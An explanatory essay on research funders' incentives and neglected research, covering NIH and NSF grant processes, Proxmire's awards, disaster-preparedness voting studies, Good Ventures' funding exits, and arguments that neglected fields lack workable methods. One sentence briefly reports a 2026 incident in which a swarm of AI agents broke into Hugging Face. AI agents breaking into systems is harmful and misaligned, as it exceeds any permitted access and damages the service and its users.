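# Research funders' incentives and the cost of neglected research

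## How research funders work and what neglect means

Research funders are the public agencies, private foundations, pooled funds and companies that choose which research to pay for. No funder can pay for everything researchers would like to do, so these choices determine much of what people study. A neglected area is one that gets less money or effort than its importance and prospects justify. People disagree about why such areas exist. Some people blame funders' incentives, because a bad grant is visible while a failure to fund good work usually isn't. Others think neglected areas mostly lack questions anyone knows how to work on, and a third group thinks they lack people who can judge the work and do it.

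### Who pays for research

Companies pay for most research and development. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that the world may have spent $3.8 trillion on it in 2024. Businesses account for 73 per cent of the spending in OECD member states. American statistics also show who supplied the money. NCSES, the statistics office of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), estimates in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) that businesses funded about three quarters of American research and development in 2024, and the federal government a little under a fifth, after adjusting for inflation.

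Two thirds of the American total, however, goes on experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products and processes and is not research in the everyday sense. Basic research came to $138 billion in 2023, or 15 per cent. The federal government is still its largest funder, but the federal share fell from 52 per cent in 2012 to 41 per cent in 2023, while the share from businesses rose from 21 to 35 per cent, according to NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the federal government paid for half of the basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit institutes in 2024 ($63.3 billion), and philanthropy for 21 per cent ($27.0 billion). Academic research with no product in sight therefore depends heavily on a few agencies and on donors.

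### From budget to grant

Research funders usually start with a budget, call for proposals, review them, and recommend which to fund before approving any grants. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, is a clear example. It spends more than 80 per cent of its $47.5 billion budget on grants.

Research money first has to be divided among areas. Congress sets NIH's budget and maintains its 27 institutes and centres, most of which have their own field, such as cancer or ageing. For 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the budget by 41 per cent and reduce the 27 institutes to eight, and Congress agreed to neither, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). Spending can still shift substantially between areas when the total is steady. NIH spent over a billion dollars less on the health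 of racial and ethnic minorities in 2025 than in 2024, a drop of 29 per cent, and $468 million more on machine learning and AI. The administration had prominently announced those priorities, but other shifts get less publicity. Public budgets for energy and environmental research in OECD countries fell by 8.0 per cent in 2024, while those for defence research grew. A battery chemist's programme can shrink in this way without anyone having assessed battery chemistry itself.

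Next, the funder publishes a call, which tells researchers what it will consider paying for. Elizabeth Ginexi's *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years* (2026) describes how staff spot a gap, work with scientists to pin down the problem, draft the text, take it to an advisory council and publish it with money set aside. Researchers can also propose their own ideas under broad standing calls, as they do for most NIH grants. According to figures cited in *Health Research Priority Setting* (Pierson and Millum, 2021), more than 75 per cent of NIH's new research grants in 2017 were not earmarked for a particular type of research.

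On paper, then, nearly every medical subject has a call open to it, but somebody has to apply. Ginexi gives the example of rare diseases, where few investigators will write a proposal unless a call shows that funding is available. Without that call, perhaps nobody applies, and reviewers never see a proposal on the subject.

How much this matters is now in dispute at NIH. Ginexi counts 756 calls published in 2024, 120 in 2025 and 14 in 2026 up to the middle of March, after the agency began to require approval from political appointees and then from the White House budget office. Lorsch, NIH's deputy director for outside research, defends the reduction in *NIH’s Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape* (2026). He counts calls open at a given moment, which fell from over 800 at the start of 2025 to fewer than 500 at the end. He argues that narrow calls made researchers bend their ideas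 to fit, and that some drew few applications or none. Ginexi replied in *The NOFO Graveyard* (2026) that his case rested on assertion. The empty calls don't settle the dispute, because staff may have defined the call too narrowly, or the field may have been so small that it needed more than one call to get going.

A narrowly worded call for proposals can also exclude good work. NSF, which funds most sciences outside medicine, may return a proposal that is "not responsive" to the call, even if the work is excellent. NSF's *Non-Award Decisions and Transactions* lists this reason alongside missed deadlines and missing sections.

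Proposals that pass initial screening go to reviewers, mostly scientists in the same field. NSF normally sought at least three outside reviews for each proposal, but since December 2025 its staff may recommend an award or a refusal with fewer, as the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF peer review process* explains. NIH is also short of reviewing time. It had more than 35,000 applications for a single round in September 2026, and NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) limits discussion in most panels to the top 30 to 35 per cent of applications, down from the usual half or so. Applications in the middle third can still be funded on written critiques alone.

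Funders' instructions to reviewers also matter. Pierson and Millum examined the instructions of ten of the largest public and charitable health funders. All ten told reviewers to assess scientific merit, the investigators and their institution. None told them to weigh how many people have the disease, and Australia's medical research council expressly told them not to. Only Cancer Research UK gave weight to how bad an illness is for the patient. A polished proposal on a minor complaint can therefore beat a rougher one on a disease that kills many people, without anyone comparing the two diseases. The study covers only one step in the funding process, and funders could account for disease burden at another, but Pierson and Millum found few signs that these ten did.

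After review, a proposal goes to a grantmaker, who finds, investigates and recommends grants. Public agencies usually call this person a "programme officer". At NSF, the officer reads the reviews, considers what else the agency already supports and recommends an award or a refusal to a division director. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee funding. At NIH, staff draw up a funding plan and the institute's director decides (NIH, 2026). At its infectious-disease institute, an advisory council must first recommend the application, according to NIAID's *Grant stage indicator*. About half of the institutes used to set a payline, a cut-off score for funding. NIH (2025) ended the practice and told institutes to consider scores alongside priorities and budgets. Directors therefore have more freedom to fund areas that reviewers scored poorly or pass over areas that they scored well.

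The director's approval no longer guarantees that a grant will be awarded. Jennifer Troyer, who ran grant operations at NIH's genome institute until the end of 2025, told NPR that awards she had signed were stopped after the health department, the budget office or the White House flagged them. Her institute had also gone from eleven grants specialists to three, so even uncontroversial awards had to wait to be processed.

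### Who can reward or punish a funder

Public agencies answer to the legislators who vote their budgets, to the government of the day and, to some extent, to applicants. Researchers whom NSF turns down receive the reviews and may ask the agency to reconsider, and Pierson and Millum found at least some indication of an appeals process at four of the ten funders they studied. But these rights cover only applications, so nobody can use them to challenge an agency for not issuing a call for proposals.

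A private foundation answers to its donor and its board. Rejected applicants can't vote it out, and it has no customers to lose. *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, a 2025 essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, presents this independence as a strength because foundations can give small sums quickly, without elaborate review, to ideas too raw to win a public competition. An $8 million grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation started the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which became one of the most cited surveys in astronomy. The same independence means that nobody is in a position to object when a donor has no interest in a subject. The essay asks large foundations to start voluntarily reporting how they divide their money among fields, which suggests that outsiders can check little of this now.

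In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and a small group of grantmakers spends it. Donors give up control of individual grants but can withhold next year's contribution, so the grantmakers need a track record to show donors. A looser alliance of government agencies, philanthropies and nonprofits finances the BRAIN Initiative, an American brain research programme, and each partner still answers to its own board or legislature.

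Companies answer to owners, who want a return, and to customers, who want products. They fund basic research, and more of it than they used to. But a company earns little from a result that its rivals can use just as well, so no single firm has much reason to fund work on a question whose answer would help everyone slightly.

### Errors, gaps and shortages

A funder makes an error of commission when it pays for work that turns out to be worthless or harmful, such as a clinical trial with too few patients to detect the effect it was meant to find. It makes an error of omission when it fails to fund work that would have been valuable. If the Sloan Foundation had refused that $8 million and nobody else had stepped in, astronomers would have lost a great deal, and there would be no record of the loss.

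Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of money or time that a choice gives up. Pierson and Millum imagine two applications to a cancer funder, one to look for markers that would reveal ovarian cancer earlier and one for a trial of immunotherapy in Kaposi's sarcoma. If the funder can pay for only one, the opportunity cost of the trial is the value of the marker research. These choices mostly concern the marginal grant, meaning the best proposal that is rejected or the weakest that is funded, because a change in the budget affects those proposals first.

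An area may lack results for different reasons. One is a funding gap, which means that useful research is not being done but would be if someone offered more money. The cancer registry for the San Francisco Bay Area is a plausible example. Its federal funding fell from $5.4 million in 2024 to $3.7 million in 2026, and its director told NPR that she was letting trained staff go. Because the registry already had the people and methods it needed, its room for more funding (the additional amount it could use well within a stated time) is probably at least the $1.7 million a year it lost, but is unlikely to be as much as $50 million.

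Money cannot buy progress on a pseudo-problem, because the question is ill-posed or no existing method can answer it. The heads of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, described a similar problem to Holden Karnofsky, who was then looking for gaps in science funding for what became Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). They said that biologists often don't understand a disease well enough to get to its root, and that pressure to pursue treatments anyway can waste money (Karnofsky 2015, *Breakthrough Fundamental Science*). A call for cures would be premature in such a case, but work on the underlying biology might go well. This kind of pseudo-problem can become tractable once somebody invents the missing method.

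A capacity shortage is a lack of researchers, founders, managers or grantmakers that leaves available money unspent. In spring 2026, one NIH institute warned that it might leave up to $500 million unspent because it had too few staff to process grants, according to HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026). NIH did commit its whole budget by the end of the fiscal year, but late and in markedly fewer awards, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026).

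### Why low spending is not yet neglect

Small or shrinking budgets don't by themselves show that a research area is neglected. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (Parhizkari and Ghiasi, 2026) divides the years since 2001 into two halves and compares each subject's average funding and number of grants from Canada's natural sciences and engineering council. Medical and social sciences gained in the later half, while space science and most branches of chemistry lost. Parhizkari and Ghiasi suggest that the decline in space science may need policymakers' attention. It may, but the figures would look the same whether good proposals had gone unfunded, researchers had moved on to better questions, or another agency had taken over the funding. Theoretical physics and chemistry fell overall but gained in the council's partnership grants, so even the direction of change depends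 on which grants are counted.

Comparing funding with need is more informative. Pierson and Millum cite estimates that the "neglected diseases" of poorer countries cause 13.5 per cent of the world's burden of ill health (in years of healthy life lost) but received well under 2 per cent of research funding in 2018. They also cite annual American spending of $10,592 per patient on cystic fibrosis and $943 per patient on sickle cell disease. The second comparison needs some care because finding a drug costs about as much for a rare disease as for a common one, so spending per patient makes rare diseases look generously funded. Neither comparison includes the other half of the definition, the prospects for what another million in funding would have achieved.

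People inside a field can help judge whether its research is neglected, though they have interests of their own. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2009), in *Undone Science*, study research that stays unfunded, incomplete or ignored while social movements or civil society groups call for more of it. So the label "neglected" often starts as somebody's claim. Most of the scientists Karnofsky spoke to made a similar claim, telling him that funders underfund bold basic research in biology. He found this plausible, but noted that such work wins many Nobel Prizes and that several very large funders already worried about the problem. He could see no clear way to establish whether there was too little of this research.

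The same doubt applies to alignment research, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is young, and people who agree that it matters still disagree about whether it has mainly lacked money, workable questions or people.

Some of this is open to evidence, including whether funders avoid unfamiliar work, how large the losses from neglect have been where anyone could estimate them, and whether more money would have led to progress. Karnofsky suspected that NIH's practice of averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals that everyone finds worthwhile over those that a few find thrilling, but his suspicion does not establish that effect. Someone who thinks workable questions are scarce can accept that funders are timid and that the losses from unsolved problems are enormous, and still deny that more money would have led to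 progress.

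## The view that funders pay for bad grants and not for missed ones

Anyone can look up a grant that a research funder gave to a foolish project. But if the funder rejects a project that would have worked, the researcher moves on to something else, and the patients who would have benefited never learn that a treatment was possible. People who blame funders' incentives for neglected research start from this difference. Their argument assumes only that grantmakers respond to praise and blame as other people do, not that they are lazy or stupid.

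### Why a large mistake can last

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on alignment, makes a general version of the argument in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He contrasts most institutions with the stock market, where anyone who notices that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it. Buying pushes the price up, so obvious mistakes don't last long. But someone who is sure that a research field deserves ten times its budget can't profit from being right, and neither can the official who could move the money. Yudkowsky lists this as one cause of lasting failure, in which the people who make the decision would gain little, or even lose, by doing what would help everyone else.

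One of Yudkowsky's examples is a study that apparently nobody had done. His wife suffered from winter depression, and ordinary light boxes had not helped. Since sunlight is far brighter than a light box, he looked for trials of much stronger indoor lighting and found none. He then hung dozens of LED bulbs around their home, which seemed to work. One household proves very little about the treatment, but Yudkowsky was more interested in why so many researchers had left such a cheap idea untested. He explained it by asking what any of them stood to gain from testing it. This is plausible, though anyone whose favourite idea has found no backers could give the same explanation.

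Some of the scientists who spoke to Karnofsky in 2015 described a milder pressure, to show results. Even grantmakers who don't fear ridicule have to report on their grants each year. Neal Lane, a former head of NSF, told him that agencies increasingly had to identify outcomes, and that this discouraged bold work. Karnofsky concluded that the most valuable science often isn't the easiest to evaluate, so a funder that insists on early, measurable results will favour the people who can supply them.

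### A worked example

Suppose a grantmaker has money for only one of two projects. The numbers below are invented to show how a sensible person could choose the worse one.

| | Safe project | Neglected project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Value to society if it succeeds | 1 | 30 |
| Expected value to society | 0.8 | 3 |
| Grantmaker's gain from a success | 1 | 2 |
| Grantmaker's loss from a failure | 0.2 | 0.5 |
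| Grantmaker's expected gain | 0.76 | −0.25 |

The grantmaker expects (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76 from the safe project and (0.1 × 2) − (0.9 × 0.5) = −0.25 from the neglected one. Society would get almost four times as much from the neglected project, but the grantmaker would rather fund nothing than fund it.

Now suppose people sometimes notice when a grantmaker passes over a neglected project. This happens with probability *q*, and the grantmaker loses 5 when it does. Choosing the safe project is now worth 0.76 − 5*q*, which drops below −0.25 once *q* exceeds 1.01 ÷ 5, so a chance of exposure just over one in five would be enough to change the decision.

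That result depends on critics blaming the grantmaker whether or not the neglected project would have worked. In practice, they mostly notice a missed grant when somebody else pays for the work and it succeeds. If only those cases count, the expected penalty shrinks to a tenth, or 0.5*q*. Even if exposure were certain, the expected penalty would be only 0.5, too little to close a gap of 1.01. To close it, the penalty would have to be more than 10 instead of 5.

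Blame for failure, including scandal and ridicule, explains less of the grantmaker's choice than the small reward for success. If nobody ever blamed the grantmaker for a failed project, the safe project would be worth 0.8 to the grantmaker and the neglected one 0.2, so the grantmaker would still choose the safe one. A success worth 30 to society brings the grantmaker only 2. With the other numbers fixed, that reward would have to be more than 12 to change the choice.

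The example also treats the chance of success as known. Society does better with the neglected project if its chance of success is above roughly 2.7 per cent (0.8 ÷ 30), but the grantmaker needs a chance of about 50 per cent before choosing it. The incentives cause harm when the chance falls between those two figures. If the true chance is 2 per cent, the grantmaker is right to refuse, even if the motive is cowardice. Real grantmakers don't know the exact chance, and an outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell whether it was right.

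### Ridicule from the Senate

The best-known examples of public blame for grants came from William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin. From 1975 to 1988 he gave a monthly Golden Fleece award for what he considered a waste of public money. The first went to NSF for an $84,000 study of why people fall in love. Another that year went to three agencies that had supported Ronald Hutchinson's research on aggression, which included measuring when monkeys clench their jaws. Proxmire later told constituents that the studies had been dropped. Hutchinson sued him for libel, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that a senator's newsletters and press releases were not immune. Proxmire settled for $10,000.

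In 1978 Proxmire gave the award to NASA's search for radio signals from other civilisations, and three years later he persuaded Congress to cut off the money. He dropped his opposition after the astronomer Carl Sagan argued the case with him, and Congress restored the funding. Proxmire gave no awards for studies that an agency had wrongly refused, and he could hardly have done so, because agencies keep rejected applications confidential.

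These cases show that odd-sounding grants carried a political risk and that some researchers lost money over them. We can't infer from them how many proposals programme officers turned down because they were afraid of being next. Experiments on grant review can come closer to measuring that.

Failure by itself doesn't seem to attract this treatment. The Good Science Project's *A New Institute for Neglected Research* (2025), a proposal for an American agency to fund what others reject, describes a 2012 federal plan to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025. After billions of dollars in spending, scientists were far from both goals, and around October 2024 officials changed the plan's web page to promise to "address" the disease through 2035. An official who spends heavily and fails against a widely feared disease is probably safer than one who spends a little on research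 into monkeys' jaws. If so, the penalty in the worked example depends on how a project sounds to an outsider before it starts, and work in neglected areas is more likely to sound strange.

Some missed grants do become known. The Good Science Project has collected several, including one for early work that led to manufactured human insulin, which NIH rejected as "an academic exercise". An NIH panel turned down Carol Greider's work on telomerase, an enzyme that maintains the ends of chromosomes, on the day she won the Nobel Prize. Francisco Mojica, who identified the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing, could not get money from the Spanish government for years after people complained about his application.

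We know about these refusals because the work went ahead anyway. Projects that ended when funders rejected them can't appear on such a list, and nobody compiles the refusals that were right. The cases also don't all suggest fear of blame. Greider's reviewers wanted more preliminary data, and a panel can apply that standard too strictly without worrying about its own reputation. Mojica's case fits the view better, since other people's complaints apparently did the harm.

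### What voters reward

Elections provide better evidence, though on a different subject. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether American voters reward a president's party for preventing disaster damage as well as for paying for it afterwards. Prevention is similar in one way to research that a funder may have missed, since people must imagine a world that didn't happen to see its value.

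They compared county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they totaled federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness in the three years before the election, then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each type of spending. They adjusted for disaster damage, the party's previous vote in the county, lasting differences between counties and national swings, so the estimates rest on changes in spending within a county from one election to the next.

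Relief spending won votes, with an increase from $1 to $10 per person associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 of relief per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. Even so, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004 and only $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, preparedness spending fell from 28 cents before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election, even counting new grants to fire departments that were mostly a response to terrorism.

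The $15 is an average over the projects that officials chose to fund. If they chose the most urgent ones first, the best project they turned down would have prevented less damage per dollar than that average. But the return would have to fall very steeply for that project to be a waste of money.

Healy and Malhotra also tested possible reasons for the voters' behavior, and the results complicate the comparison with research. If voters had simply credited the wrong president, projects that started and finished within one term should have won more votes, but they didn't. Large projects did no better than small ones, and spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters did reward relief paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris.

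Debris removal is easy to see, so voters' failure to see the benefit can't be the whole explanation. They may just like receiving money. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so we can't learn much from the data about how voters would respond to prevention that paid them directly. Even if they would reward it, that wouldn't help research funders much, because the benefits of research are usually collective.

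A disaster can draw attention to an omission for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2 per cent of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection and levees as their top concern. The two questions differed, but the drop is large enough to suggest that attention faded quickly.

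Others doubt that voters are so indifferent. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found more public support for preparedness than legislators typically assume. Both findings can be right, because people may say they want preparedness and still not vote on it. But if legislators have misread the public, the penalty is smaller than they believe.

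In 2019 Sean Gailmard and John Patty offered another explanation, using a formal model to show that sensible voters would favour relief over prevention if they were unsure how well prevention worked. A foundation's board is in much the same position when a project with a one in ten chance of success fails. It can't tell from the failure whether the grantmaker took a good risk or was careless, so it may punish the grantmaker in either case.

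### Rewards and blame among alignment funders

Most grantmakers who fund alignment research work for private foundations and pooled funds, whose budgets senators don't vote on, but people who have done the job describe some of the same pressures. Julian Hazell made grants on AI governance for two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety. He wrote in 2026 that a grantmaker who makes a great grant can't expect many peers to know about it. Grantmakers have nothing like a researcher's paper to show for good work, and many of the successes that impressed Hazell most were too sensitive to describe. He was trying to persuade people to become grantmakers, so he had little reason to exaggerate this drawback. His account fits the worked example, in which the small reward for success causes most of the harm. He also said that organisations are slow to give new staff authority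 over money partly because a bad judgement call is costly and hard to check.

In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the journalist Ben Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, whether he cared that many people find some of its causes, such as shrimp welfare, weird. Berger replied, "I think being weird is a cost," but he thought philanthropy should often accept it.

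Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, is the main funder of grants recommended by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2024 it announced that it would leave a handful of sub-areas, worth less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, and by default would not expand into new causes in the near term. It said that it had added areas too fast for its leaders to engage with them all, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Funders rarely acknowledge missed opportunities in advance, but Good Ventures wrote that "we very likely are leaving significant opportunities for impact on the table".

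Berger explained the consequences for applicants in a forum post, also titled *An update from Good Ventures*. His example of a lost opportunity was research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which his staff had wanted to explore. The post didn't list all the areas affected. One commenter named wild animals, invertebrates, digital minds and gene editing, and another participant said that some of the exits were on the AI side. The exits did not include technical alignment research as a whole, and Moskovitz wrote that he felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety". The episode shows how a leading alignment donor makes decisions, but it isn't evidence that he neglected alignment.

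Moskovitz answered critics at length in the comments. Of the areas he was leaving, he wrote, "I generally believe they are all valuable (in expectation anyway)." He added that they had downsides for the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible and had shaped much of his giving. For instance, work on digital minds might lead people to think that worries about AI depend on machines becoming conscious. He later withdrew part of this comment because he thought readers had misunderstood it.

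He particularly disliked the suggestion that he was only protecting his image. In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, he called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as more limited than his money. But he acknowledged that his choice could mean giving up some value: "I prefer to leave potential value on the table than persist in that situation."

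Moskovitz also explained why he couldn't escape blame by giving the money to an independent group and letting it choose the grants. He had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that he would remain "responsible for the grants downstream of our decisions in the eyes of the world". As an example, he said many people in San Francisco associated him with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but in 2019 his foundation had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported him. A public statement explaining this helped only a little.

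Other parts of the episode fit the view less well. One reason Moskovitz gave for no longer funding insect welfare was that nobody had yet convinced him to fund it instead of the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs. That is an ordinary judgement about opportunity cost, and he may have been right.

People also noticed these omissions at once. Moskovitz complained that critics "lay blame on me even for the things we don't do". The exits had left behind grantees who knew what they had lost, and Good Ventures was so dominant in some fields that people held it responsible for the gaps. A subject it had never funded would have had fewer people to complain. The worked example also leaves out that a funder who expects punishment for omissions can make them harder to find. Moskovitz said he would "choose to be less legible" because critics used any extra information against him.

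A donor's staff can also become more cautious than the donor. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that a good project could no longer get funding unless its risk to the donor's reputation was obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka's organisation had lost access to this money, and the hosts called the episode pretty one-sided, so his account deserves some scepticism. But the mechanism is believable, because employees who can't ask how much risk the donor would tolerate have good reason to be cautious.

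### Donors who can afford unpopular bets

The richest private donors could lose every grant they make without hardship, so they may not need to be as cautious as a public official. Berger told Smith that philanthropy is the natural home for causes with a strong ethical argument but no voting majority or market behind them. People had found Coefficient's interest in AI safety very strange ten years earlier, but he thought its early spending there now looked "quite prescient". In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse the attack. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and given it $36 million the previous November.

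A donor can evidently win prestige by backing something odd before others do. In the worked example, a success would then bring the donor far more than 2, and anything above 12 would make the neglected project the better choice for the donor as well. Funding many such projects also helps. Someone who funds 20 unrelated projects, each with a one in ten chance of success, has an 88 per cent chance that at least one will succeed, and admirers will probably remember that one. This is good reason to doubt that every funder must prefer safe projects.

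The prestige that funders gain from good early grants is a weaker answer to the claim that incentives cause neglect. It arrives years after the grant, and only if later events make the grant look good. If AI progress had stalled in 2020, Open Philanthropy's early AI grants might look eccentric today, although they would have been just as reasonable when it made them. The prestige also goes mainly to the donor and the organisation. If Hazell is right that peers rarely hear about good grants, little of it reaches the employee deciding whether to recommend the next strange project. And Good Ventures, which had no voters or customers to fear, still gave up work that it considered valuable.

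Other donors filled some of the gaps Good Ventures left. Rethink Priorities, a research group, had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. According to a contributor to the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the Navigation Fund, another philanthropic funder, agreed to support the group's insect work through 2026, but other invertebrate and wild animal projects still had no secure funding. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider research on digital minds.

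One donor's reluctance does much less damage in a field with several independent donors, because an applicant who seems embarrassing to one can go to another. In a field with one dominant donor, that person's tolerance for criticism and fatigue can determine which subjects survive. Moskovitz seemed to agree when he wrote that "my apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources".

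## The view that neglected areas often lack workable questions

A second donor can help an applicant whom the first found embarrassing, but only if the applicant has a plan that might work. Several well-known writers on science have thought that such plans are scarce. In their view, a subject can matter enormously and still deserve little money because nobody knows how to make progress on it. A funder who rejects such a subject may therefore be making a sound judgement.

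### Importance and a way to attack

In *You and Your Research* (2008), the transcript of a 1986 talk, the mathematician Richard Hamming asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. He had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. He said that nobody there had worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though success with any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He told his audience that "it's not the consequence that makes a problem important," and he didn't count these problems as important because nobody had a reasonable attack on them.

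Hamming still criticized researchers who stick to safe topics. He complained that many of his colleagues never asked what the important problems in their field were, and said great scientists keep ten or twenty of them in mind while they wait for a method to turn up. So someone has to keep thinking about a problem during the years when nobody can attack it.

Peter Medawar, a British biologist who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the immune system, had made a similar point in a 1964 book review, which Today in Science History traces to the magazine New Statesman. He called research "the art of the soluble" and thought that good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve. He concluded that this is why some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on the agenda of practical research. Taylor quotes the passage in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*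 (2008).

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, explained how a whole field can come to leave such problems alone. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists spend most of their time on puzzles, meaning questions that their shared theories and instruments give them good reason to think they can answer. He wrote that pressing problems such as curing cancer or creating a lasting peace may not be puzzles, since they may have no solution. He also argued that the shared theories that make scientists so productive can cut them off from socially important problems that can't be stated in those theories' terms.

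### Weinberg's criteria

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, turned these ideas into advice for governments. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963), he proposed two questions that only specialists can answer: whether a field is "ready for exploitation" and whether its scientists are competent. He added three about the field's value to technology, neighbouring sciences and society, which people outside the field should help to answer. He thought these three mattered more, because society doesn't owe scientists a living merely for being good at something they enjoy.

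Weinberg then graded five fields. Molecular biology did best, while high-energy physics lost marks because its discoveries had little bearing on other sciences or on human welfare. He thought the researchers in psychology, sociology, anthropology and economics were able and their subject was relevant to every part of human life. But he doubted that they knew how to attack their most important problems, and he thought spending had to stay tiny until they had fruitful starting points that most of them accepted.

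He also gave the example of the United States, which didn't wait. It began a fairly large programme on controlled nuclear fusion in 1952 because officials thought success was much closer than it turned out to be.

Weinberg's own grades show how hard it is to judge whether a field is ready. He gave high marks to nuclear energy, for which he admitted "passion and aspiration", and predicted that with a tenth of the effort going into crewed spaceflight, engineers could within ten or fifteen years develop reactors to tap a practically unlimited store of fuel. More than sixty years later, only a handful of such reactors supply electricity, partly because uranium is cheap. He may have been too pessimistic about psychology. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found a productive way to study human judgement with little more than short questionnaires. They managed on a small budget, and it's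 hard to say whether a large one in 1963 would have brought their idea any sooner.

### How missing methods could explain missing money

These writers supply most of an argument that low spending is often correct. Extra money helps only if a question matters and somebody has a way to work on it. Researchers usually know better than funders which questions they could make progress on, since their careers depend on choosing well, and they send in few proposals on other questions. Funders who receive few good proposals on a subject fund little work on it. Spending is then low because few researchers see a way to make progress, and a grantmaker with perfect incentives would spend no more.

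If *V* is the value of solving a problem and Δ*p* is the amount by which a grant raises the chance of solving it, the grant is worth *V* × Δ*p*. When no method exists, Δ*p* is close to zero, so the grant can be worth little even if *V* is very large. People who campaign for a neglected area often discuss only *V*.

But funders can pay people to look for a method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search costs $5 million and has a 5 per cent chance of finding one. If it succeeds, another $100 million will buy a 50 per cent chance of a result worth $1 billion. That later work would be worth $400 million after its costs, so the search is worth 0.05 × $400 million, or $20 million, which is four times what it costs. It is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1.25 per cent. A funder who asked only whether a method exists today would reject it. But nobody knows the true chance, as with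 the grantmaker's choice between two projects.

Medawar thought immunology, his own field, had suffered because researchers looked for treatments too early. In a lecture described by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he blamed its "snail-like progress" in the first half of the twentieth century on immunologists' view of it as an applied science. Progress became fast, he said, once the field attracted people who mainly wanted to understand how the immune system works. He was one of them, so he had a stake in this account. If he was right, though, immunologists lacked methods for decades partly because of what they and their funders had chosen to work on.

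A shortage of proposals is also too weak as evidence to show that an area lacks workable questions. As with Ginexi's rare diseases, researchers may not apply because no call has promised money, so the shortage can result from the funder's own earlier decision.

Specialists do not always know best, either. Weinberg warned that members of expert panels share the same enthusiasms, so that "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". He mainly worried that panels would ask for too much money for their own subject, but shared enthusiasms could also make them too hard on newcomers. He wrote that researchers who referee each other's papers check whether the work follows the field's rules but seldom whether those rules are sound. People who have spent twenty years with one method know its prospects well but may know very little about a rival's. Weinberg wanted scientists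 from neighbouring fields on every panel.

### Neural networks and CIFAR

Canada's support for neural networks is a good test of the argument, because most specialists thought the approach had failed. A neural network is a program loosely modelled on the brain that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer writes. Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the idea in the 1980s. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly publicly funded non-profit, made him a fellow in 1987, according to its own account, Sandusky's *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024). Canada's natural sciences and engineering council also funded him, so public agencies hadn't abandoned him.

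In 2004, when most computer scientists still had little interest in neural networks, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others asked CIFAR for a new programme. About 15 of them met Mel Silverman, a physician who advised CIFAR on which programmes to fund. He noticed that the others went quiet when Hinton spoke, and he liked the group's ambition and willingness to risk their standing among colleagues. CIFAR agreed to the programme, which Hinton led for ten years.

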